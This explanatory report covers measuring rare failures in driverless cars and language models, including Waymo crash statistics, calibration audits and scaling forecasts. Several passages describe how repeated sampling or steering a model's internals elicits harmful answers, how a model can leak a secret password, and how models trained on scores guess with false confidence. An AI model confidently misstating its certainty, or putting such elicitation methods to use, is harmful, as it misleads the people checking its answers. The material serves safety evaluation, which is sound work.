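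Finding and fixing faults during the test also becomes less productive. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system whose developers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose only from 289 to 1,054. With that average as the measure of capability, the elasticity of testing time is about 1.9, so testing time grew faster than reliability. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, and each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less. This is only one program, but Littlewood and Strigini had seen the same pattern repeatedly in their own work.

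### The same car under a fixed and a tightening standard

Kalra and Paddock concluded that driverless cars become harder to assess accurately as they improve, because their failures become so rare. This is true of only some claims about a car.

Suppose a regulator requires a death rate below the 2013 human rate, and keeps that requirement as cars improve. The test remains 275 million miles long, and a better car is more likely to pass it. If the regulator instead wants to know each car's own death rate to within 20%, the test has to continue until there have been about 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96. The safer the car, the longer that takes:

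| Car's true death rate | Miles to show it is below the human rate | Chance of no deaths in those miles | Miles to estimate its own rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 275 million | 5% | 8.8 billion |
| A tenth of the human rate | 275 million | 74% | 88 billion |
| A hundredth of the human rate | 275 million | 97% | 881 billion |

Lowering the permitted death rate tenfold also makes the zero-death test ten times longer, or 2.75 billion miles. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes the same difficulty with language models that make almost no mistakes on a standard test. By the rule of three, showing that a model is right 99.999% of the time takes about 300,000 correct answers in a row. Checks of whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy can have the same problem.

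Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that a car is safer than human drivers when some deaths do occur. If the car is 20% safer, an even chance of showing it takes about 5 billion miles, and an 80% chance takes 11 billion. If the car is only 5% safer, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100. But the distance falls quickly as the advantage grows, so this claim is easier to assure for a more capable car. Their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for a car that halves the death rate, though it is only rough when so few deaths are likely.

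If capability is measured in miles per death, the length of test needed to show that a car meets a fixed limit on its death rate does not depend on capability. The test needed to estimate the car's own rate to within a fixed percentage grows in proportion to capability, and the test needed to show an advantage over human drivers shrinks as capability grows. In none of these cases does test length grow faster than capability. The command and control system was different because its testing time included the search for faults.

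The human standard also changes slowly. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raised the number of miles a car must drive without a death to pass the test from about 173 million to 275 million. A promise that a car will be as safe as the average driver therefore gets harder to keep as that rate falls, even if the car doesn't change.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

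The time the test takes depends on the size of the fleet. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could finish in six weeks what would take 100 cars more than 12 years. The test looked impossible in 2016, when Google's experimental fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven only 1.3 million miles in six years.

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 127 million miles by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's *Waymo Safety Impact* page now gives 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, more than double the total nine months earlier.

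The company compares its crashes with police records for ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. It counts every crash involving its vehicles, regardless of fault. For injury crashes, it raises the human figure to allow for an estimated 32% that drivers never report to the police.

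| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

All three differences are statistically significant. The last row is based on about three crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Some narrower comparisons are still inconclusive. For example, Waymo vehicles were in nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, while 13 would be expected at the human rate.

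Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the rule of three, even if the taxis had caused no deaths over that distance, this would only just show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. If their true death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, there would still be about a 45% chance of at least one death. The national rate is also a poor match for city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads.

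Counting serious injuries instead of deaths is reasonable and makes the test much shorter. At a rate of 0.21 per million miles, about 14 million miles without a serious crash would be enough. This substitution assumes that whatever prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths, which is likely true of preventing speeding and drunk driving, but less certain for preventing a rare software fault that has no human equivalent.

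A larger fleet shortens the wait but exposes more people to the risk under test. If Kalra's 10,000 cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people during the six weeks. Waymo therefore relies on a safety case before each release and uses its crash record afterwards to check that process. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software driving each car involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation can test rare events without waiting for them to happen, but only those that someone has thought to simulate.

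### Updates and new cities

The 271 million miles cover every version of Waymo's software and hardware since the company began operating without human drivers. Waymo says that splitting the record by version would leave too few miles in each part for useful comparisons. Recent versions account for more of the miles because the fleet is now larger. Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's overall effect on road safety, but it gives weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

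Littlewood and Strigini explain that an update meant to fix a known fault can make a program worse by any amount, and that test data alone can rule this out only if the new version also runs for a long time without failing. Suppose a company replaced its software every month (an invented schedule) and drove 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's current rate. Each version would cover about 17 million miles. A clean record over that distance would be enough to show that serious crashes were rarer than with human drivers, but the same test for deaths requires about sixteen times as many miles, so no version would complete it before being replaced.

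The developer could argue that every earlier update went well. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of evidence. For an observer with no other information, n successes in a row imply a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. After 20 good updates that is about 95%, far too low for a system that millions of people use. Better evidence would come from knowing that an update changed very little, or from testing the changed part separately. Faster progress makes this kind of assurance harder because developers have less time to build a record for each version, but the difficulty comes from the speed of change and would be the same for a weak system updated every month.

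New places pose a similar problem, because a failure rate depends on the surroundings as well as the software. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) includes early figures for Atlanta, where Waymo had no serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1.2. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time, so this alone is very little evidence that Waymo is safer there.

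Results can also differ between cities. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own record through June 2026 shows 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two comparisons cover different years and types of crash, so both could be right, but nobody would have expected the institute's Austin result from the good record elsewhere. None of Waymo's five areas has much snow, so the record provides little evidence about winter driving.

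### Forecasting failures from near misses

Language models get far more use than taxis, with billions of queries a day, so a one-in-a-million failure would occur thousands of times daily. OpenAI now replays past conversations with a new model before release, a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. This method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages (The Daily Pac, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding*, 2026). At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily.

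The rule of three uses only whether each trial failed, so a test that also records how close each trial came to failure could provide more information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Anthropic, does this by measuring the probability that a given query will produce the unwanted output. A model may refuse a dangerous request every time a tester tries it and still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of complying.

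They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), because extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores will rise by equal steps with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose, for example, that one query in 100 scores at least −2 and one in 1,000 at least −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.06% and 6.6%. Extending the line gives a score of at least 0 for one query in 10,000 and at least 1 for one in 100,000, or probabilities of 37% and 69%. A test of 1,000 queries in which the model rarely misbehaves can therefore lead to a forecast that some query in a larger deployment will usually make it misbehave.

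Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the error in percentage points was small. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

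When this works, it greatly reduces the amount of testing needed. But the deployments in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, and Jones and colleagues drew both sets of queries from the same source. The researchers suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli's voting programs give reason for caution, because there too a pattern could hold throughout any practical test but break down at the failure rates that mattered.

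Measuring p can take thousands of attempts at each query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests without using tricks to get around their safeguards. On a single attempt, Llama-3.2-1B answered 16.6% of the requests harmfully, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% harmfully. After 10,000 attempts at each request, they had answered 99.5% and 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. A quick test would find the smaller model's weakness but miss most of the larger model's. These are only two models, but they illustrate how a safer model can need a longer test to reveal much the same kind of fault.

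Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of attempts needed. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce the same text, the estimate for the original is one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It could miss a type of failure that the unsafe version rarely produces, and it requires access to the model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses the harder case without that access, and estimates how often ten open-weight and two frontier models consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

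Reducing the effort each measurement takes does not help if the test lacks the kind of query that causes the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that turns up once in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, but it would appear about a hundred times in ten billion uses. If the model's response to this prompt cannot be inferred from its responses to common ones, no forecasting method can make up for the prompt's absence from the test.

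Schwarzer and Niekum tried the Anthropic method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and they found no trend with size. This is some evidence against the idea that forecasting gets steadily harder as models grow, although the leading models are far larger than these.

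Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast, much as certified training makes a network easier to verify. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of about three.

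The training needs safeguards because it can make a model more predictable by making it less safe. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out the rule that stops the training from raising a prompt's risk, the forecasts still improved, but the model's highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

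## Whether stronger models know when they are wrong, and what it costs to check

Rare failures are less dangerous when a system reliably warns of them. A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If a well-calibrated medical model gives some answers with 99% confidence and others with 60%, a hospital can have its doctors check only the doubtful ones. This reduces the work of checking answers, but somebody must first verify that the model is well calibrated.

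### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here are 100 invented answers:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
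| 95% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 5 points |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.065

A model with a low ECE may not give confidence scores that help anyone find its errors. This model got 77 answers right, so if it had reported 77% confidence on all 100, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could use the scores to decide which answers to check. ECE can also fall just because a model gets more answers right. A model that always reports 90% confidence has an ECE of 0.5 when its accuracy is 40% and 0.1 when its accuracy is 80%, though in both cases its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

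### Calibration and model size

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) compared the probabilities that Anthropic's models assigned to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were correct, and found that calibration improved with model size. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the base model, trained only to predict text, an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.007 on part of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. The ECE rose to 0.074 after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

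Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in *Nature*. They compared older and newer models from three families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The newer models got more answers right, but they also gave wrong answers to many questions that the older ones had avoided, and people checking the answers often missed the mistakes. Some of the avoidance consisted of off-topic replies from weak models, which does not show that those models knew their limits. The newer models were larger and had also received more post-training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

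Later work suggests that post-training affects calibration more than size does. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, measuring a model's confidence in an answer as the probability that it would give an answer with the same meaning. Base models were well calibrated at every size, even below a billion parameters. A common form of post-training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, made calibration much worse, while training on example answers did much less harm. The proposed explanation is that predicting text uses a "proper" loss, which a model minimises by giving the true probabilities, and training on preferred answers does not. Working through a problem step by step before answering could also break calibration.

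Size seems to help on some other measures. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compared how unpredictable a model's own writing is with how unpredictable it finds human writing. The mismatch changed with size roughly as theory predicts, and the predicted rates imply that doubling a model's size cuts the mismatch by about 20% on programming problems but only 7% on stories. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that, when neither model reasoned before answering, a 70-billion-parameter model was better calibrated than an 8-billion one, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.035. Longer reasoning made the smaller model overconfident. The study lacked the computing resources to test the larger model with longer reasoning, which is how people now use the strongest models.

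A lower ECE in larger models can also have the mundane explanation given above. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) asked models of up to about 7 billion parameters to state their confidence. The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task, even when a model scored below chance on questions about common misconceptions. Larger models had lower ECE because their higher accuracy was closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with size.

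The same seems true of some much larger models. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, tested three post-trained models on MMLU, using the probability each assigned to its chosen option:

| Model | Average confidence | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 96% | 16.0% | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 98% | 16.5% | 0.143 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99% | 27.3% | 0.262 |

All three models gave most of their answers with over 99% confidence, so each model's ECE is only a little lower than its error rate. The more accurate models have lower ECE mainly because they make fewer mistakes, and only slightly because their confidence is lower.

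Reinforcement learning can make models' calibration worse. In *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), training with a reward for correctness alone preserved accuracy but made calibration substantially worse, while a reward for calibration alone lowered expected calibration error but clearly reduced accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) suggests a mechanism. Words such as "however" often mark points where a chain of reasoning could change direction, and standard reinforcement learning makes the less likely directions even rarer. The model then follows one line of argument with too much confidence. This also weakens the common test of sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, because the samples may all repeat the same mistake.

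### Why models guess

A model can avoid a wrong answer by saying that it doesn't know, but most tests give no credit for this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores on such tests will therefore end up with models that guess.

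They also argue that we should expect some errors even before post-training. If a fact such as an obscure person's birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has no pattern to learn it from. When a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. It can still be well calibrated, since it can spread its probability over many dates. The problem arises when post-training teaches it to pick one date and state it as fact.

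They propose telling the model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer scores zero, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident, and with a penalty of 9 points, only when it is more than 90% confident.

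The best-known current test of guessing is AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

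Capability can't explain most of this spread. Carbon scored one point higher than Opus 5.5 on the firm's overall index of capability at the time, but guessed less than a quarter as often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported rates of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the question set, although the two models had the same overall score. Weak models can also have very low rates. The lowest rate on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters.

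The rate has not moved steadily in one direction within companies either. The Decoder, a news site, reported 86% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's rate then fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's rate had already dropped by 38 points between two versions of Gemini 3 (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The questions changed in October 2026, so small differences across that date mean little. But swings of about 40 points between closely related models suggest that developers can change this behaviour a great deal through training.

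Whether guessing is a fault depends on the cost of a wrong answer. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. For Opus 5.5 this was 48, which together with its 50% rate implies that it got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. The table applies different penalties to the same answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
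|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 48 | 46 | 29 |

Each model comes first under one of the three rules. Nobody told the models that a wrong answer would lose nine points, and Opus 5.5 might have declined far more often if it had been told. The hallucination rate depends on how well a model can tell its good answers from its bad ones and how sure it has to be before it answers. A fairer comparison would make every model answer the same share of questions and count the mistakes.

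Benchmark makers have started to change their scoring. In its current overall index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to not guessing. In a separate index of models that make quick decisions, it now adjusts the score for each answer according to the model's confidence in it. If Kalai and colleagues are right, such rules should lead developers to train models that guess less.

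### How many labels a calibration check needs

Measuring calibration requires labels, meaning answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Wang calculates how many are needed and summarizes the result as "better models are harder to audit".

Let ε be the model's error rate and m the number of labels. A third quantity, L, limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. If L is 1, the gap at 90% confidence can differ from the gap at 85% by at most five points. Without some limit, a model could be overconfident at 90.1% and underconfident at 90.2%, and grouping the answers would hide both. Wang's main result is that for the worst pattern L allows, the best possible estimate of ECE has a typical error of about

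(Lε/m)^(1/3).

The formula comes from a compromise over how finely to group the answers. With B equal groups, averaging within a group can hide variation of up to about L/B. A single right-or-wrong label has variance ε(1 − ε), which is roughly ε when errors are rare. Each group has about m/B labels, so the random error in each group is about √(εB/m). More groups reduce the hidden variation but increase the random error. The two are equal at B = (L²m/ε)^(1/3), when both are (Lε/m)^(1/3).

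To show that no method could do much better, Wang constructs patterns of miscalibration from many tiny bumps, each as steep as L allows. Two collections of these patterns can have different ECEs but produce nearly identical labels, so no calculation from the labels can reliably tell them apart. The proof falls short of the formula by a logarithmic factor, which Wang suspects is an artefact of the proof method.

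If δ is the largest acceptable error in the estimate, the formula gives m = Lε/δ³. With L and all the constants set to 1, the number of labels is:

| Error rate | Labels if δ is half the error rate | Labels if δ is fixed at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | about 310 | 20,000 |
| 5% | 3,200 | 6,250 |
| 1% | 80,000 | 1,250 |

As with driverless cars, the trend depends on whether the standard tightens as the system improves. If capability is one divided by the error rate, the number of labels needed for an audit has an elasticity of 2 under the tightening standard, so it grows faster than capability. Under the fixed standard the elasticity is −1, so better models need fewer labels. In an example from Wang's appendix, with δ fixed at 0.01, the number of labels falls from 350,000 at an error rate of 35% to 10,000 at 1%.

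There is a good argument for the tightening standard. A model that is wrong 1% of the time but assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.01. An ECE estimate accurate only to within 0.02 can't distinguish it from a perfectly calibrated model, even though the first model's confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. But a fixed tolerance is enough for someone who uses the probabilities only in aggregate, such as an insurer estimating the total cost of a model's mistakes.

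Both columns also assume that L stays the same as models improve. The evidence on this is poor, because Wang gives two sets of estimates for the same three models on the same exam, one ranging from 1.4 to 2.5 and the other from 1 to 5. The number of labels is proportional to L, so this uncertainty alone could change the number of labels severalfold.

A more important assumption is that the miscalibration follows the worst possible pattern. The models Wang tested were mostly overconfident. When confidence is too high everywhere, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. For Llama-3.1-405B that is 0.96 − 0.84 = 0.12, close to the measured 0.118. Estimating an average takes only about ε/δ² labels, so with δ at half the error rate, the three rows of the table would need about 25, 80 and 400 labels. The number still rises as errors become rarer, but only in proportion to capability.

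Wang's data fit this simpler picture. With 14,042 labels, the formula gives a "verification floor" of 0.025 for this model, below which differences in calibration should be undetectable. But the 95% interval for its ECE, found by resampling the answers, runs from 0.113 to 0.124, a margin of less than 0.006 either way. Resampling does not capture the variation that grouping hides, though this matters little if the model is overconfident throughout.

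Limiting the number of confidence levels has a similar effect. If a system can only report one of ten levels, an evaluator has ten averages to estimate and does not need L. This takes about 10ε/δ² labels, or 4,000 instead of 80,000 at an error rate of 1% under the tightening standard. The elasticity is again 1. The number of labels grows faster than capability only if a model's confidence varies continuously and its miscalibration keeps changing direction at a very fine scale.

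Wang also claims that every leading model is already beyond a "verification horizon", where there is too little labelled data for a meaningful check. The calculation assumes that a model's error rate is one divided by the square root of its number of parameters. Llama-3.1-405B would then make about one mistake in 640,000 answers, but its measured error rate on the exam is 16%. At a 16% error rate, by the formula above, a few hundred labels would meet the tightening standard, and the exam has over 14,000.

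Many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. If a model's error rate is ε, a sample of fewer than about 1/ε labelled answers will often contain no errors. The rule of three comes from the same limit. Test makers can avoid this problem by replacing the questions that models usually get right, as Artificial Analysis did for AA-Omniscience in October. Errors then stay common enough to measure, but somebody has to write and mark harder questions, and the result describes calibration on those questions, not in ordinary use.

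### Checking without labels

Labels are expensive, so developers would like to do without them, for example by having a model assess its own answers or another model's. Wang argues that these assessments provide no information about calibration, however many answers are assessed.

The proof compares two cases in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence. In one case its confidence is correct, and in the other it is wrong by as much as L allows. An evaluator without labels sees identical data in both cases and so gives the same estimate. In at least one case, that estimate is off by at least half the difference between the two correct values. For L of 1 or more, Wang puts this unavoidable error at a half or more.

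The error can be this large only if the two cases are very far apart. A model that reports 84% confidence would have to be right 84% of the time in one case and almost never in the other, and anyone who had seen its score on an ordinary exam could rule out the second. The proof also assumes that the judge has no knowledge of the world. If a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, a judge that has learned some geography can mark the answer wrong. Its marks are imperfect labels, but they still carry information. The proof does imply that somebody needs real labels to find out how good the judge is, and that without them, mistakes shared by the judge and the model will stay hidden.

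Wang's experiments provide little support for the stronger claim. Models' confidence predicted their accuracy, but in most cases it had no statistically significant correlation with the size of the calibration gap. However, some of these correlations seem to come from only three groups of answers, since a correlation of −0.50 has a p-value of 0.67 when there are three data points. That is too few to show that there is no relationship.

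### Choosing what to label

An evaluator who needs labels can still choose which answers to label. In Wang's active querying method, the evaluator first labels some answers at each confidence level to learn whether the model is overconfident or underconfident there, then uses the remaining labels where the direction is clear. Once the direction is known, the absolute value in the definition of ECE no longer causes difficulty, and the evaluator only has to estimate averages. Wang's formula for the error is √(ε/m), which does not depend on L. On the exam data, 2,000 labels chosen this way gave errors of 0.008 to 0.009 for all three models, whereas the worst-case formula for ordinary sampling gives about 0.05 for Llama-3.1-405B.

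The proof that this always works is incomplete. It assumes that the direction will be unclear only over a narrow range of confidence, but L limits only how fast the calibration gap can change. The gap could therefore stay close to zero across the whole range, as it does for a well-calibrated model. The saving is most certain for models that are plainly overconfident, where the simple average does as well without any special choice of labels.

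### Pipelines of several models

Many AI systems pass work through several steps, such as finding a document, summarising it and answering a question about it. If each step can multiply the sharpness of the calibration curve by L, then K steps can multiply it by Lᴷ. Wang concludes that the number of labels needed to check the system grows at least as fast. An agent with ten steps and L = 2 would then need 1,024 times as many labels as a single model. This would be a serious problem for assurance, because the strongest current systems work in long chains of steps.

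The conclusion does not follow from the theorem. The sharpness of the whole system can be at most Lᴷ + 1, and an upper limit on sharpness cannot give a lower limit on the effort needed to check it. Later steps might smooth out what earlier ones did, or correct their mistakes. Wang acknowledges that the analysis uses the worst case, but the headline figure of 1,024 requires every step to reach its limit. If L is 1, the formula gives no exponential growth.

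Wang's one test on real models had two steps, with Llama-3.1-405B passing its output to Qwen3-Next-80B. The estimated L was 3.05 for the pair and 1.41 for the Llama model alone. This fits the idea that combining models can make calibration harder to measure, but two steps can't show exponential growth. The longer pipelines in the experiments were synthetic.

An evaluator can also ignore the steps and compare the system's final answers with its final confidence. If the system reports that confidence as one of ten levels, the earlier calculation applies whether it took one step or a hundred, and the number of labels needed depends only on the error rate and the tolerance. Each label may require much more effort, because marking the result of a day's work takes longer than marking a multiple-choice answer. Finding which step caused a mistake is a separate task, and could well become harder as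 the number of steps grows.

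## Forecasting what a model will do before it is trained

A calibration check needs a finished model, but developers would like some evidence before they pay for a large training run. They can get it for a language model's average error, which falls so regularly with the amount of training that they can use small models to predict the error of a large one. If everything else about a model were as regular, scale would make assurance easier, because cheap experiments on weak models would provide the evidence about strong ones.

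### The power law for loss

This error is called the loss. Raschka (2026) explains how to compute it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. An evaluator shows the model the start of a text, looks up the probability the model gave to the fragment that comes next, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results over many fragments. If a model gives two correct fragments probabilities of 50% and 25%, the results are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04.

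The scaling law relates the loss L to the computation C used in training:

L = E + aC^(−b).

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, because no predictor can be certain what a person will write next. The other term is the loss that more training can remove. The constant a sets its size, and b sets how fast it shrinks.

Suppose test runs with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation reach losses of 3.3, 2.5 and 2.1 (the figures are invented). The first hundredfold increase removed 0.8 and the second removed 0.4. Each gain is half the previous one, which makes b about 0.15. Further gains of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and so on would add up to 0.4, so E is 2.1 − 0.4 = 1.7. A run with 100 million units, 10,000 times the largest test run, should therefore reach 2.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.8. Small measurement errors change the forecast only slightly. If the third run had reached 2.12, the forecast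 would be 1.85.

According to its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results. The final loss, measured on internal code that was not in the training data, fell on the fitted curve. Isola (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, a set of MIT lecture slides, labels the distance between the two ends of this curve "10,000x savings", because a developer can choose a design using the small models. A hundred of these small runs would add about 1% to the computation used in training, so the computation needed to support such a forecast does not grow out of proportion as models get larger.

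OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's score on each group using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. Most of the predictions were good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. On another test, where models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had done worse than smaller ones among GPT-4's predecessors. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extending it would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

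### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic had described this limit a year earlier, in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion version was correct 8% of the time and the 175-billion version 80%. gwern recalls in *scaling hypothesis* that the benefits of scale continued as OpenAI had forecast, but that GPT-3's ability to pick up a new task from a few examples was a different and more surprising kind of gain.

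In 2026, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same complaint about OpenAI's loss figures, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave these jumps a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the test. Consider a task of 50 steps that succeeds only if every step is right, and assume that the steps are independent:

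| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size instead of jumping.

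The jump is still real, and it matters to anyone who wants the whole task done. A rise from 0.5% to 61% in the last column turns a useless system into a useful one, or a harmless one into a dangerous one. But the jump can be predictable. The negative logarithm of the success rate is 50 times the negative logarithm of the accuracy per step, which gives 5.3, 2.6 and 0.5 for the three rows. That series is much easier to extend than the percentages, and OpenAI forecast the logarithm of GPT-4's pass rate for the same reason. The forecaster still needs enough data on the weak models, because fifty attempts by the model in the first row will probably produce no successes, and the tester may conclude that the ability is absent when it is only rare.

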